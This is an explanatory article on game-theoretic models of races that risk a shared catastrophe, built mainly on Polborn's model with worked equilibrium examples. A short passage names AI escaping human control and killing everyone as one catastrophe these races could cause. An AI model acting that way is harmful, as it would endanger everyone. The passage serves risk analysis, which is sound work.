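# Interior equilibria in technology races that risk a shared catastrophe

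## What a race with a shared catastrophe is

A race with a shared catastrophe is a competition in which whoever has the strongest technology wins a prize, but pushing the technology too far ruins every competitor. Economists and political scientists study such races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They mainly want to know whether rivals who understand the danger will hold back, and by how much.

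The best-known historical case dates from July 1942. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) records that Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and a few other physicists met at Berkeley that month to study how nuclear weapons might work. Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air around it. If the heat made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy released might make nearby nuclei fuse too, and the reaction might not stop. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton wrote in his memoirs that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Most of the physicists did not worry for long. In Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015), Bethe recalls working through the problem and finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed.

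A precise limit first appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation with Compton. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had exceeded about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe's later reply, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's memoirs almost word for word. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how anyone decided.

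Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, objects to assigning a probability to the explosion igniting the air. Any given physical model predicts either that the air ignites or that it does not, so the real uncertainty is whether the physicists had picked the right model. They sometimes picked the wrong one, as Ord (2022) shows in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* with the Castle Bravo test of 1954. The bomb exploded with three times the predicted yield because its designers had assumed that one of the lithium isotopes in the fuel would contribute nothing.

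Ord points out that a secret German test could have set off the same fire, so American caution alone could not have removed the danger. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg would not promise that a fission chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler disliked the prospect. Polborn counts this among Hitler's reasons for not pursuing a bomb. Ball's explanation is more convincing. He argues that the German scientists doubted they could deliver one in time to affect the war. Speer's account, which Ord quotes at greater length, also begins with Hitler's view that there was little profit in the matter. Germany never came close to a working weapon, but the Americans did not know this, and Ord judges that racing was reasonable given what they feared.

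In a race with a shared catastrophe, the side with the stronger weapon wins a prize, but both sides risk a disaster that would harm them both. Each player chooses how far to push its technology. This choice is its *looseness*, written x. The fewer restrictions a player puts on its technology, the higher its x, and the stronger and riskier the technology. The highest possible level is x̄. Polborn gives a catastrophe the value −1, surviving but losing the value 0, and winning the value π, the *prize value*.

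Taken literally, Compton's remark means π = 0, since no victory would then justify any added risk. If the bomb turned certain defeat into certain victory, accepting a chance p of catastrophe in order to win would be worthwhile only when (1 − p)π is greater than p. Under that assumption, Buck's figure implies a π of about three in a million. Polborn suggests that a more realistic estimate of the risk might have been 1 percent, which would raise the threshold for π to just above 0.01.

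### From two options to a continuous choice

Suppose that two states, North and South, develop the same dangerous technology, and that each can control it tightly (x = 1) or loosely (x = 2). The chance of catastrophe depends on the looser state, and is 5 percent if both control the technology tightly and 20 percent if either controls it loosely. If there is no catastrophe, the states have even odds of winning if both make the same choice, while a loose state has an 80 percent chance of beating a tight one. Let π, the ratio of the benefit of winning to the harm of a catastrophe, be 0.5.

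When North is loose and South tight, both survive with probability 0.8, and North then wins with probability 0.8. North's expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.12. The other combinations work the same way:

| North's payoff | South tight | South loose |
|---|---|---|
| North tight | 0.188 | −0.120 |
| North loose | 0.120 | 0 |

A player's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, taking the other players' choices as fixed. If South is tight, North's best response is to stay tight. If South is loose, North's best response is to go loose too, because the risk is already 20 percent and North would lose the contest by staying tight without making anyone safer. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing its choice alone. Here it is a Nash equilibrium for both players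 to be tight, and also for both to be loose.

The first of these is fragile. If going loose carried a risk of 8 percent instead of 20, North's payoff from being loose against a tight South would rise to 0.288. Each state would then go loose whatever the other did, and each would get 0.15, less than the 0.188 it could have had.

Real developers have more than two settings to choose from, and a continuous choice needs a rule for the odds at every pair of levels. Such a rule is a *contest success function*: it turns the players' strengths into their chances of winning. If the players can divide the prize, the textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* notes, the same function can describe their shares. The most common version takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock, and Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, call it the workhorse of the economics of conflict. With N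 players, and with looseness as the measure of strength, player i wins with probability

xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α).

The exponent α is the *decisiveness* of the contest, and a higher α favours the strongest player more. With α = 2, a player at looseness 2 facing one at looseness 1 wins with probability 4 / (4 + 1), or 80 percent, which is the four in five given earlier.

North and South can now choose any looseness up to x̄ = 2. The chance of catastrophe when the looser state chooses x is F(x) = 0.05x², which again gives 5 percent at 1 and 20 percent at 2. When both states are at 1, neither can raise its payoff by moving alone to 2, but either can by loosening slightly. If North moves to 1.1, the risk rises from 5 to about 6 percent, and North's chance of winning, given survival, rises from 50 to about 55 percent. Its payoff rises from 0.188 to 0.197. So the tight outcome, which was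 an equilibrium when the only alternative was 2, is no longer one.

North's best response to a rival at 1 is about 1.28. South's best response to that is about 1.34. Further responses rise by smaller and smaller amounts and settle near 1.35, where each state does best by matching the other. When both states are at that level, the risk of catastrophe is about 9 percent.

This is an *interior equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose a looseness below the maximum. A *corner equilibrium* lies at an end of the permitted range. The corner that matters in these races is *maximal recklessness*, where every player chooses x̄. North and South also have that equilibrium, with both at 2. Every common level between 1.35 and 2 is an equilibrium of their game, because a state that chooses a lower level than its rival worsens its own odds without changing the shared risk.

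### Survival and the hazard rate

The *survival probability* is 1 − F(x), the chance that the disaster does not happen. For North and South it is 95 percent when both choose 1, about 91 percent at 1.35 and 80 percent at 2.

One can picture the danger as a threshold at an unknown level of looseness. Everything below it is safe, and the first player to reach it destroys everyone. A player considering one more step wants to know how likely that step is to cross the line, given that the looseness already chosen has not. The *hazard rate* measures this. It is the rate at which catastrophe strikes as looseness increases, given that it has not struck yet:

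F′(x) / [1 − F(x)],

where F′(x) is the slope of F, the extra risk per unit of looseness. In the example the hazard rate is about 0.105 at x = 1 and 0.25 at x = 2. An extra 0.01 of looseness therefore carries a chance of disaster of roughly one in a thousand at the first level and one in four hundred at the second. As North and South climb, each step adds more risk and improves the odds of winning by less, and this is why the climb ends at 1.35. Where danger builds up over time instead, the hazard rate has the same meaning per month or per year.

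### Patent races and pollution

Economists had a large theory of technology races before anyone added a catastrophe to them. *Patent races* (Belleflamme 2014) defines a patent race as two or more firms pursuing the same new product or process. The first to invent it takes the patent. In the standard model, which *Publish or Perish* compares to a sporting contest, the loser accepts defeat and leaves. In the usual notation of contest theory, a firm's payoff is its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus what it spent. A losing firm therefore loses only what it spent on research.

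A race with a shared catastrophe differs from a patent race in what players can lose and what restrains them. A firm that quits a patent race stops losing money, but a state that gives up a dangerous technology remains exposed to its rival's version. Even the likely winner has reason to fear what the likely loser is doing. The cost of research limits effort in a patent race, whereas loosening a restriction may have no direct cost. In Polborn's basic model it has none, so only the shared risk can restrain a player. He knows of no earlier contest model in which a competitor's effort raises both its own chance of winning and the probability of a common disaster.

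A race with a shared catastrophe resembles pollution in that one party's decision harms others, which economists call an *externality*. A factory that dumps waste into a lake bears only part of the damage. The more factories there are on the shore, the smaller each one's part and the less reason it has to stop. But a competitor that triggers a shared catastrophe suffers the full loss itself, however many others suffer too. As Polborn puts it, "Dead is dead". The competitor's interest in its own survival therefore gives it a reason for care that a polluter among many lacks.

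Rivalry gives developers a reason to take less of that care. A lone developer in Polborn's model has nobody to beat and so no reason to accept any risk, whereas a factory alone on its lake would still save money by dumping. A developer with a rival also ignores the harm it does to that rival. When North moves from 1 to 1.1, it considers its own gain of about 0.009 but not South's loss of about 0.035, which comes partly from the added risk and partly from South's worse odds of winning.

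### Two meanings of regulation

The word "regulation" causes some confusion in this literature. Polborn mostly uses it for limits that competitors set for themselves, such as how much a laboratory lets its own system do unsupervised. In his conclusion, it means a remedy that might be imposed on everyone from outside. When he states that all players choose minimal regulations under certain conditions, he is referring to the limits they set for themselves, not predicting what a legislature would do.

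Neither North nor South would keep to a limit of 1 voluntarily. If South alone limits itself to 1, North goes to 1.28, and South then does better by abandoning its limit. Both would welcome an outside authority that could hold them both to 1, because each would then have an expected payoff of 0.188, compared with about 0.136 at the interior equilibrium of 1.35.

### The main present application

Most current interest in these models concerns artificial intelligence. In that setting, looseness is how much a developer allows its system to do independently, and the prize is the advantage of a more capable system. The catastrophe may be an AI that escapes human control and kills everyone. Polborn also allows for milder disasters that would still hurt every competitor, such as the sudden replacement of most traditional jobs.

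## A model in which each side sets its own restrictions

North and South are a special case of Polborn's general model, which allows any number of players N ≥ 2, each of which may value victory differently. Every player develops its own version of the same technology, and all choose their looseness xᵢ, between 0 and x̄, at the same time. In the wartime case, x could be the yield of the bomb.

Polborn's original paper introduces x as a "degree of restraint", although a high x means very little restraint.

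### One threshold for everyone

F(x) is the chance that the unknown threshold lies at or below x. Polborn assumes that the lowest values of x are completely safe and that F rises smoothly above them. He also assumes that F(x̄) is less than 1, so the technology may be harmless even without restrictions. If F(x̄) were 1, a player facing a rival at x̄ would be certain to die and would have nothing to compete for.

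Since all the players face the same threshold, the shared risk depends only on the least careful of them. This is called *weakest-link risk*. A second player whose restrictions are equally loose adds no danger, and a careful player protects nobody unless all the others are equally careful. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied the same structure for goods that benefit a whole group, and found that people voluntarily provide considerably more of such a good when the smallest contribution decides how much everyone gets. Polborn is less hopeful because his players also compete, and being careful puts them at a disadvantage.

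*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and likewise assumes that only the leader's technology can cross the unknown threshold, no matter how close behind the other firm is. The assumption suits a danger that lies in the technology itself, such as the risk of igniting the atmosphere. It suits accidents less well, because a second careless laboratory adds to the risk.

The players do not know where the threshold is. If they did, they could all stop just short of it and run no risk, because none of them would take the last step into certain disaster. Knowing the threshold also mattered in the laboratory climate games that *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews, where groups had to invest enough in cutting emissions to avoid a dangerous threshold. Groups usually succeeded when they knew the threshold, but when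 they did not know it, cooperation collapsed and catastrophe was almost certain. Those players had to pay for safety, however, whereas the players in Polborn's model give up only a competitive advantage.

Polborn also applies the model to criminal gangs fighting over a city. A more violent gang is more likely to win, but the government will crack down on all of them if violence exceeds some unknown level.

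### The payoff

If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for the prize under the Tullock formula, which gives player i a chance sᵢ of winning. The formula uses the same number, x, for looseness and strength. This loses little generality, because if strength were some other increasing function of looseness, we could rescale x to measure strength directly and adjust F to match.

With catastrophe worth −1, losing 0 and winning πᵢ, and with x_max as the highest looseness that anyone chooses, player i's expected payoff is

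Uᵢ = [1 − F(x_max)] πᵢsᵢ − F(x_max).

A small change makes this easier to use. Since −F is the same as (1 − F) − 1, adding 1 to the payoff gives

Uᵢ + 1 = [1 − F(x_max)] (1 + πᵢsᵢ).

Adding 1 to every payoff does not change which choice is best, and it makes a catastrophe worth 0, losing worth 1 and winning worth 1 + πᵢ. The payoff is then the survival probability multiplied by the value of surviving, which is 1 for being alive plus πᵢsᵢ for the chance of the prize. When North and South are both at 1, each gets 0.95 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.1875, which is 1 more than the earlier payoff of 0.188 before rounding. All later payoffs are on this scale.

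### How much risk the prize is worth

The prize value π determines how much added risk of catastrophe a player will accept for a better overall chance of surviving and winning. A player with π = 0 accepts no added risk. With π = 0.1, a player will accept one more percentage point of risk if that raises its chance of surviving and winning by at least ten points. With π = 1, a gain of one point is enough.

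A player facing a choice like Compton's, between certain defeat and a gamble on victory or catastrophe, will gamble if the chance of catastrophe is at most π / (1 + π). This limit is 1 in 11 when π is 0.1, and 1 in 2 when π is 1.

Putting a finite price on human extinction may seem strange, but Polborn compares it to the "statistical value of life". Economists calculate that value from people's willingness to take slightly more dangerous jobs for somewhat higher pay. A value of $10 million therefore does not mean that many people would agree to die for that amount.

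Polborn considers it a mild assumption that π is below 1, because almost everyone would refuse a coin toss between a prize and death, whatever the prize. This is persuasive when the alternative is to carry on living as before. But the alternative in the model, which he calls the status quo, is losing to a rival, and that may be much worse. If extinction is worth 0 and victory 1, a state that values defeat at 0.5 has a π of 1, and a state that values it at 0.2 has a π of 4. A government that expects defeat to mean the death or enslavement of most of its people could therefore have a π well above 1 without being greedy for victory.

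A separate line of work gives some idea of the size of π for commercial prizes. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a society should use an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year of use. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption is worth the same (logarithmic utility), society should use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and has a 1 in 3 chance of killing everyone. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, the best choice carries a total risk of only 4 percent, or 2 percent if it falls faster still. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should not use the AI in any of these cases.

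One can convert these results into values of π by dividing the gain from greater wealth by the value of life at today's living standards. With logarithmic utility, becoming 55 times richer gives a π of about 0.67. In the two more cautious cases, even infinite wealth would give a π of only about 0.17 or 0.08. AI that also lengthened lives would be worth more, and Jones finds it could justify much larger risks. His calculation compares greater wealth with life as it is now, so it has little bearing on a war.

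### Why nobody stays tighter than its rivals

Suppose one player has tighter restrictions than its loosest rival. If it loosens them to match that rival, its chance of winning rises, while the chance of catastrophe stays the same because the rival already determines it. The player is better off, so its original choice was not a best response. Therefore, in any equilibrium where each player picks a single level instead of choosing at random, all players are equally loose.

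This holds for any player that cares about the prize, however little. Suppose South's π is only 0.1, while North's is 0.5 and North has chosen 1.35. Two players as cautious as South could both have stopped at about 0.68, with a risk of about 2.3 percent. But if South stays at 0.68, it still faces the 9 percent risk that North has created, and it has only about a 20 percent chance of winning if both survive. By moving up to 1.35, it gets even odds at no extra risk. Only a player with π = 0 has no reason to match North, since better odds are worth nothing to it.

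The players also never stop within the completely safe part of the scale. Loosening restrictions there adds no risk, so each player does it to improve its odds of winning. Just beyond the safe part, loosening slightly more adds almost no risk but still brings a real advantage, so they continue. Every equilibrium therefore involves some risk of catastrophe, as long as at least one player wants to win.

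### Why the most reckless player decides

Now suppose that everyone is at the same level x̂, so each has a 1 in N chance of winning if they survive. Nobody wants to tighten, for the reason just given. A player who loosens to some higher level y changes two probabilities. Its chance of surviving and winning changes by some amount G, and the chance of catastrophe rises by R = F(y) − F(x̂). The move is worth

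πᵢG − R.

G and R are the same whichever player moves, because all players start from the same level. If G is zero or negative, nobody gains by moving. If G is positive, the player with the highest π gains the most, so if that player has no reason to loosen, nobody does. Polborn calls this player the most reckless, and its π alone determines which common levels are equilibria.

The other players' caution then makes no difference. If North's π is 0.5 and South's is 0.1, the lowest level at which they can both settle is 1.35, the same as if South cared as much about winning as North does. Making South more afraid of the catastrophe would not lower the risk, but making North as cautious as South would allow them both to stop at 0.68. An outsider would also find it hard to tell which of them to persuade, because their restrictions would be equally loose.

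The argument depends on the players being equally capable. If one player got more strength from equally loose restrictions, G would differ between players, and the player with the highest π might not have the most to gain from loosening.

### Why many levels can be equilibria

Maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium, however small the prize or likely the catastrophe, because nobody at x̄ can go higher and nobody gains by tightening alone. The players would all prefer a lower common level, which would improve their chance of survival without changing their odds of winning. North and South each get 1.000 when both are at 2 and 1.136 when both are at 1.35, but neither can bring about the better outcome by itself.

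Many of the levels below x̄ can also be equilibria, because a player who tightens alone removes no risk, while one who loosens alone adds risk for everyone, including itself. If all its rivals are at one level, a player's payoff plotted against its own looseness has a *kink* at that level. Below the kink, loosening changes only the player's odds of winning, so its payoff rises. Above the kink, loosening also increases the risk, so the payoff may start to fall.

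The effect is visible when North moves by 0.1 from a level that it shares with South, with π back at 0.5 for both:

| Common level | North tightens by 0.1 | North stays | North loosens by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.163 | 1.188 | 1.197 |
| 1.35 | 1.119 | 1.136 | 1.135 |
| 1.6 | 1.076 | 1.090 | 1.082 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 1.000 | not possible |

At level 1, North does best by loosening its restrictions, so that level is not an equilibrium. At 1.35 and 1.6, it does best by keeping them as they are, and at 2 it cannot loosen them any further.

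An ordinary contest has no such kink, because a contestant bears the burden of its own effort at every level. *An Introduction to Contests* explains that one can often find a candidate for the equilibrium by looking for the effort level at which a slight increase would bring neither gain nor loss, and then check that this level is the contestant's best choice. In Polborn's model, a small loosening may leave the player strictly worse off, and so may a small tightening. An inequality therefore replaces the usual equation, and a range of levels can satisfy it. One still has to check larger changes, since a player might lose from a small change but gain from a large one.

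A similar pattern appears in the *minimum-effort game* from economics, which *An experimental study of costly coordination* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) tested in the laboratory. Each player chooses an effort and receives the lowest effort in the group, minus a cost for each unit of its own effort. When all players choose the same effort, a player who alone works harder increases its own cost without raising the minimum. A player who alone works less lowers the minimum, and loses more from this than it saves, provided that a unit of effort costs less than 1. Every common level of effort is therefore an equilibrium, from the lowest to the highest.

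Polborn's game is nearly a mirror image, in which the highest choice counts instead of the lowest. But the safest levels are not equilibria in his game, because the contest gives each player a reason to leave them. Players already at a dangerous level are in much the same position as a group stuck at low effort, because no player gains by moving first, although all would gain by moving together.

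### When looseness costs money

Polborn also considers a version in which x is a costly activity, such as investment in the dangerous technology. A player behind the leader must then pay to catch up, and may decide that the better odds are not worth the cost. If all the players value winning about equally, they still choose the same level, but players who value it much less than the others may stop at a lower one. When the players are similar enough to share a level, whether it is an equilibrium still depends on the player with the highest π.

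Without costs, maximal recklessness is the only equilibrium when the contest favours the strongest player enough. Polborn notes that this is no longer true if the cost of each further step is large enough. He otherwise expects the main results to hold, but he does not fully work out the version with costs.

The result that maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium depends on looseness being free. It no longer holds when looseness has a cost, because a player who tightens saves money. Suppose that North and South each pay 0.12 per unit of looseness, whatever happens afterwards. When both are at 2, more looseness improves a player's prospects at a rate of only 0.10 per unit, so each would do better to tighten. The equilibria now run from about 0.98 to 1.76, instead of from 1.35 to 2, and the risk of catastrophe ranges from about 5 percent to 15.5 percent. There is still a range of equilibria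 because a player who tightens alone still removes no risk.

Polborn's later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), uses a different trade-off, in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same total resources among more firms raises the risk. Firms may keep racing even when the expected value of success is negative. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well stay in and try to win.

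## When restraint can be an equilibrium

In the earlier example, a chain of best responses led North and South to a looseness of 1.35. Polborn derives a condition that gives this level directly and applies to any number of players and any risk curve. Suppose one player loosens its restrictions by 1 percent while the others stay where they are. The condition compares the percentage increase in that player's payoff if everyone survives with the percentage decrease in the chance that everyone survives. Here π is the highest prize value among the players, because the most reckless player determines which common levels are equilibria.

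### The effect of one small step

Suppose that all N players are at a common level x, and one of them moves to a slightly higher level y. That player is now the loosest, so its choice sets the risk for everyone. On the scale where a catastrophe is worth 0, its payoff is

[1 − F(y)] × (1 + πs), where s = y^α / [(N − 1)x^α + y^α].

Loosening lowers the first factor, the survival probability, and raises the second, the value of surviving. For small changes, the percentage change in a product is the sum of the percentage changes in its factors, so we can calculate the two effects separately and add them.

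Take survival first. Loosening by 1 percent raises looseness by 0.01x, which adds about 0.01xF′(x) to the risk. As a share of the survival probability, this is a fall of ε(x) percent, where

ε(x) = xF′(x) / [1 − F(x)].

The *survival elasticity* is the percentage fall in survival probability when looseness, x, rises by 1 percent. It equals the hazard rate multiplied by x.

The value of surviving takes a little longer:

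1. The player's strength, y^α, rises by about α percent.
2. Its chance of winning is its own strength divided by everyone's total strength. It supplied 1/N of that total, so the total rises by only α/N percent. Its chance of winning therefore rises by α − α/N percent, which is α(N − 1)/N percent.
3. That chance was 1/N to begin with, so it rises by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. Multiplying by π gives the value of those points to the player.
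4. Surviving was worth 1 + π/N before the step. Dividing by this amount turns the gain into a percentage.

The result is the *gain elasticity*, the percentage rise in the player's payoff if everyone survives:

A = [(N − 1)απ/N²] / (1 + π/N) = (N − 1)απ / [N(N + π)].

Loosening by 1 percent therefore changes the player's payoff by about A − ε(x) percent. The player gains from a small step whenever A is greater than ε(x), so a common level below x̄ can be an equilibrium only if

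A ≤ ε(x).

Suppose North and South are the only players, so N = 2, with α = 2 and π = 0.5. If one of them loosens by 1 percent, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 50.5 percent. With a prize value of 0.5, that increase is worth 0.0025, which is 0.2 percent of the 1.25 that surviving is worth, so A = 0.2. At a looseness of 1, the same step lowers the survival probability by only 0.105 percent, so each player wants to loosen. At 1.35 the survival elasticity reaches 0.2, and the players stop loosening.

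Polborn gets the same inequality by differentiating the payoff. In his version, the gain is the extra expected prize per unit of looseness, (N − 1)απ/(N²x). The loss is the hazard rate multiplied by 1 + π/N, the combined value of the life and the 1-in-N chance of the prize that the player would lose in a catastrophe. Multiplying the gain and the loss by x and dividing them by 1 + π/N gives A and ε(x), respectively.

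### What the two sides measure

The gain elasticity depends only on the contest, so it would be the same for a harmless technology. It is also the same at every common level, because the Tullock formula depends only on the ratio between the players' strengths. A player that is 1 percent looser than its rivals has the same advantage whether the rivals are at 1 or at 2. The percentage gain from getting ahead therefore stays constant as all players loosen, and only a rising survival elasticity can stop them from loosening further.

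The prize value π appears in both the gain from winning and the loss from dying, so A grows more slowly than π. As π becomes very large, A approaches an upper limit of (N − 1)α/N. Even a player that cared only about winning would have some reason for restraint, because it cannot win if everyone is dead.

The survival elasticity depends only on the technology. In Polborn's example, raising looseness from 100 to 101, or by 1 percent, lowers the probability of survival from 0.6 to 0.588, or by 2 percent. The survival elasticity is therefore about 2, ten times what was needed to stop North and South.

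Outside this literature, the same quantity is called the *generalized failure rate*. According to *Estimating Distributions with Failure Rate Properties from Noisy Quantile Data* (2026), Lariviere and Porteus introduced it in 2001, and in pricing it represents the price elasticity of demand. A shop with no costs should keep raising its price until a further 1 percent increase would lose it 1 percent of its sales. A player in a race raises looseness in much the same way, but stops when a further 1 percent increase would reduce survival by A percent.

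In both settings, if the elasticity rises steadily, there is at most one level at which ε(x) overtakes A. The condition fails at every level below it and holds at every level above. North and South's survival elasticity rises from 0.105 at a looseness of 1 to 0.5 at 2, which is why their equilibria include every looseness from 1.35 upwards.

Fudenberg and Koh make nearly the same comparison for two firms that advance their technology over time. A firm that continues for another instant raises all its future profits by some proportion but also exposes them to the hazard rate. If its rival's technology stays fixed, the firm wants to stop once the proportional gain no longer exceeds the hazard rate. Dividing Polborn's inequality by x puts it in this form, with A/x as the proportional gain.

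*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an equation as the condition for an interior equilibrium. Each AI laboratory in the model adds its own risk to the total, so slowing down always removes some danger, even if rivals are faster. The payoff therefore lacks the kink that produces the inequality in Polborn's model, and at an interior equilibrium the loss from a slightly higher speed must equal the gain.

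### Two ways for restraint to fail

If A is greater than ε(x) at every level below x̄, no interior equilibrium exists. Polborn points out that this can happen because the survival elasticity is too small or because α is too large.

Suppose first that North and South's technology were five times safer, with F(x) = 0.01x². The survival elasticity would reach only about 0.08 at the maximum looseness of 2, well below their A of 0.2, so both would choose 2. But the risk there would be only 4 percent, compared with 9 percent at the interior equilibrium of the original game. A race without an interior equilibrium is therefore not necessarily very dangerous, since players may drop their last restrictions because those restrictions added little safety.

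Survival elasticity can also be low when the risk is high. A player is restrained by the danger its next step would add, not by the danger its rivals have already created. If the risk rose quickly to 50 percent and then hardly increased, players already past the steep part would have almost no reason to stop before x̄.

The other failure comes from the contest. If α were 6 instead of 2, North and South's A would be 0.6. The survival elasticity never exceeds 0.5 on the original risk curve, so both would again go to 2, this time with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. They would do so because a small lead would be worth more, even though the technology would be as dangerous as before and neither player would care more about winning.

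For any positive prize π, however small, a large enough α leaves maximal recklessness as the only equilibrium. This is because the gain elasticity is proportional to α and can grow without limit, while the survival elasticity has a maximum, since F has no sudden jumps in slope and some chance of survival remains even at x̄. How large α must be depends on the prize and the risk curve.

### Linear risk

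Polborn works through the case in which risk rises in a straight line, F(x) = γx, where γ is the risk added by each unit of looseness. The slope of F is then γ at every level, and the survival elasticity is

ε(x) = γx / (1 − γx).

This is the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of survival, or in betting terms the odds of catastrophe. Players have no reason to take another small step once those odds are at least A. At the lowest level that meets the condition, the odds are exactly A, and the probability of catastrophe is

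γx = A / (1 + A).

For two players with π = 0.1, the gain elasticity is A = 0.1α / (2 × 2.1) = α/42. If α = 3, A is 1/14 and the probability of catastrophe is 1/15, or 6.7 percent. If α = 30, A is 5/7 and the probability is 5/12, or 41.7 percent.

These are high risks for players who care so little about winning, and given survival, each has the same even odds of winning as it would with no risk. When α is 3, each player's payoff is 14/15 × 1.05 = 0.98. Certain defeat in complete safety is worth 1, so each would prefer that to this equilibrium. When α is 30, the payoff falls to about 0.61. But a player who gave up unilaterally would still not be safe.

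The equilibrium risk does not depend on the slope γ. If each unit of looseness became twice as dangerous, the players would stop at half the looseness and face the same risk. A safety improvement that halved γ would lead both players to loosen twice as much, so neither would gain an advantage. The risk would fall only if they reached x̄ before doubling their looseness.

The linear case also covers some curved risk functions, because looseness can be measured on a different scale. North and South's risk curve is F(x) = 0.05x², but if we measure their looseness by z = x², their risk becomes 0.05z, a straight line. Their strength, which was x², is now z, so α falls from 2 to 1. This makes A = 0.1, and the formula gives a risk of 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1 percent, the same as before.

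A value of α therefore means little without knowing the scale used to measure looseness. Changing the scale from x to x² halves both A and ε, so the comparison between them stays the same. Two races with the same α can differ greatly if their risk curves differ.

### Why a small step is not enough of a test

Everything so far concerns a player who loosens slightly, but a Nash equilibrium must also survive larger deviations. Polborn states the full requirement in his Proposition 2. On the scale used here, a common level x is an equilibrium if, for every y between x and x̄,

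[1 − F(x)](1 + π/N) ≥ [1 − F(y)](1 + πs),

with s as defined above. He correctly describes A ≤ ε(x) as a necessary condition. But in the linear example he takes the lowest level that meets it to be the least risky equilibrium, and this holds only if no larger step pays.

*STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek, 2026) defines two standards weaker than a full Nash equilibrium. At a *first-order Nash equilibrium*, no player's payoff slopes upwards in any direction the player can move. At a *local Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by moving a short distance. A first-order equilibrium is also a full Nash equilibrium if every player's payoff is *concave* in its own choice, meaning that the payoff curve bends downwards throughout. The definitions assume smooth payoffs, so one has to check the slope on each side of Polborn's kink,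 but the same distinction applies.

For two players and linear risk, the test for small steps gives the right answer. Each player starts with a 50 percent chance of winning. As one pulls ahead, its chance approaches 100 percent, so each further percent of looseness brings a smaller gain, while the survival elasticity keeps increasing. If the first small step does not benefit the player, no later one can make up for it. The figures of 6.7 and 41.7 percent are therefore correct.

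Ten players are another matter. Polborn plots the risk against the number of players for π = 0.1 and α = 30, using the formula for linear risk. The following check of that formula is not in his paper. With N = 10,

A = (9 × 30 × 0.1) / (10 × 10.1) = 27/101 ≈ 0.267,

and the formula gives a catastrophe probability of A/(1 + A) = 27/128, or 21.1 percent. If all ten players stay at this level, each has a 1 in 10 chance of winning given survival, and a payoff of

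0.789 × (1 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.797.

Now let one player loosen by 10 percent. Because risk is linear, it also rises by a tenth, from 21.1 to 23.2 percent, and the survival probability falls to 0.768. The player's strength rises by a factor of 1.1³⁰, which is about 17.4. Against nine rivals with a strength of 1 each, its chance of winning becomes 17.4 / (9 + 17.4), or about 66 percent. Its payoff is now

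0.768 × (1 + 0.1 × 0.66) ≈ 0.819.

The player has added about two percentage points of risk and raised its chance of both surviving and winning by about 43 percentage points. It is better off, so the level given by the formula is not an equilibrium. A player with π = 0.1 would have accepted twice as much added risk for the same improvement.

The table compares this player with one who has a single rival, again with π = 0.1 and α = 30. In each case everyone starts at the level given by the formula.

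| One player loosens by | Two players: chance of winning | Two players: payoff | Ten players: chance of winning | Ten players: payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.6125 | 10% | 0.7970 |
| 1% | 57% | 0.6124 | 13% | 0.7972 |
| 5% | 81% | 0.6082 | 32% | 0.8038 |
| 10% | 95% | 0.5929 | 66% | 0.8186 |
| 15% | 99% | 0.5721 | 88% | 0.8241 |

Every step lowers the payoff when there is one rival, but with nine rivals every step in the table raises it above the starting value. A step of about 15 percent raises it the most.

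The reason is the shape of the Tullock formula. As a player's strength grows while its rivals' strength stays fixed, its chance of winning follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Two equally strong players are each in the middle of the S, where the curve has already begun to flatten. Ten equally strong players are each near the bottom, where the curve is *convex*, meaning that every further step adds more to the chance of winning than the last.

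The gain elasticity A measures only the effect of the first small loosening. At the start, 1 percent more looseness raises the value of surviving by 0.27 percent. Once the player has loosened by about 7.6 percent, it is as strong as its nine rivals combined, and another 1 percent raises that value by 0.71 percent. The survival elasticity has by then risen only from 0.27 to 0.29, so the player gains much more from loosening further than the almost nothing it gained from the first step.

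At 21.1 percent, the ten players therefore have only a first-order equilibrium. The slope is zero there but turns positive immediately, so even a small move leaves a player better off. If everyone were at a level with a 25 percent risk, a player would lose by loosening 1 percent but gain by loosening 10 percent. That is a local equilibrium, which someone who tested only small changes would mistake for a stable outcome. The least risky true equilibrium has a catastrophe probability of about 34 percent, well above the formula's figure. This difference affects what one can say about adding competitors.

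### The same mistake in ordinary contests

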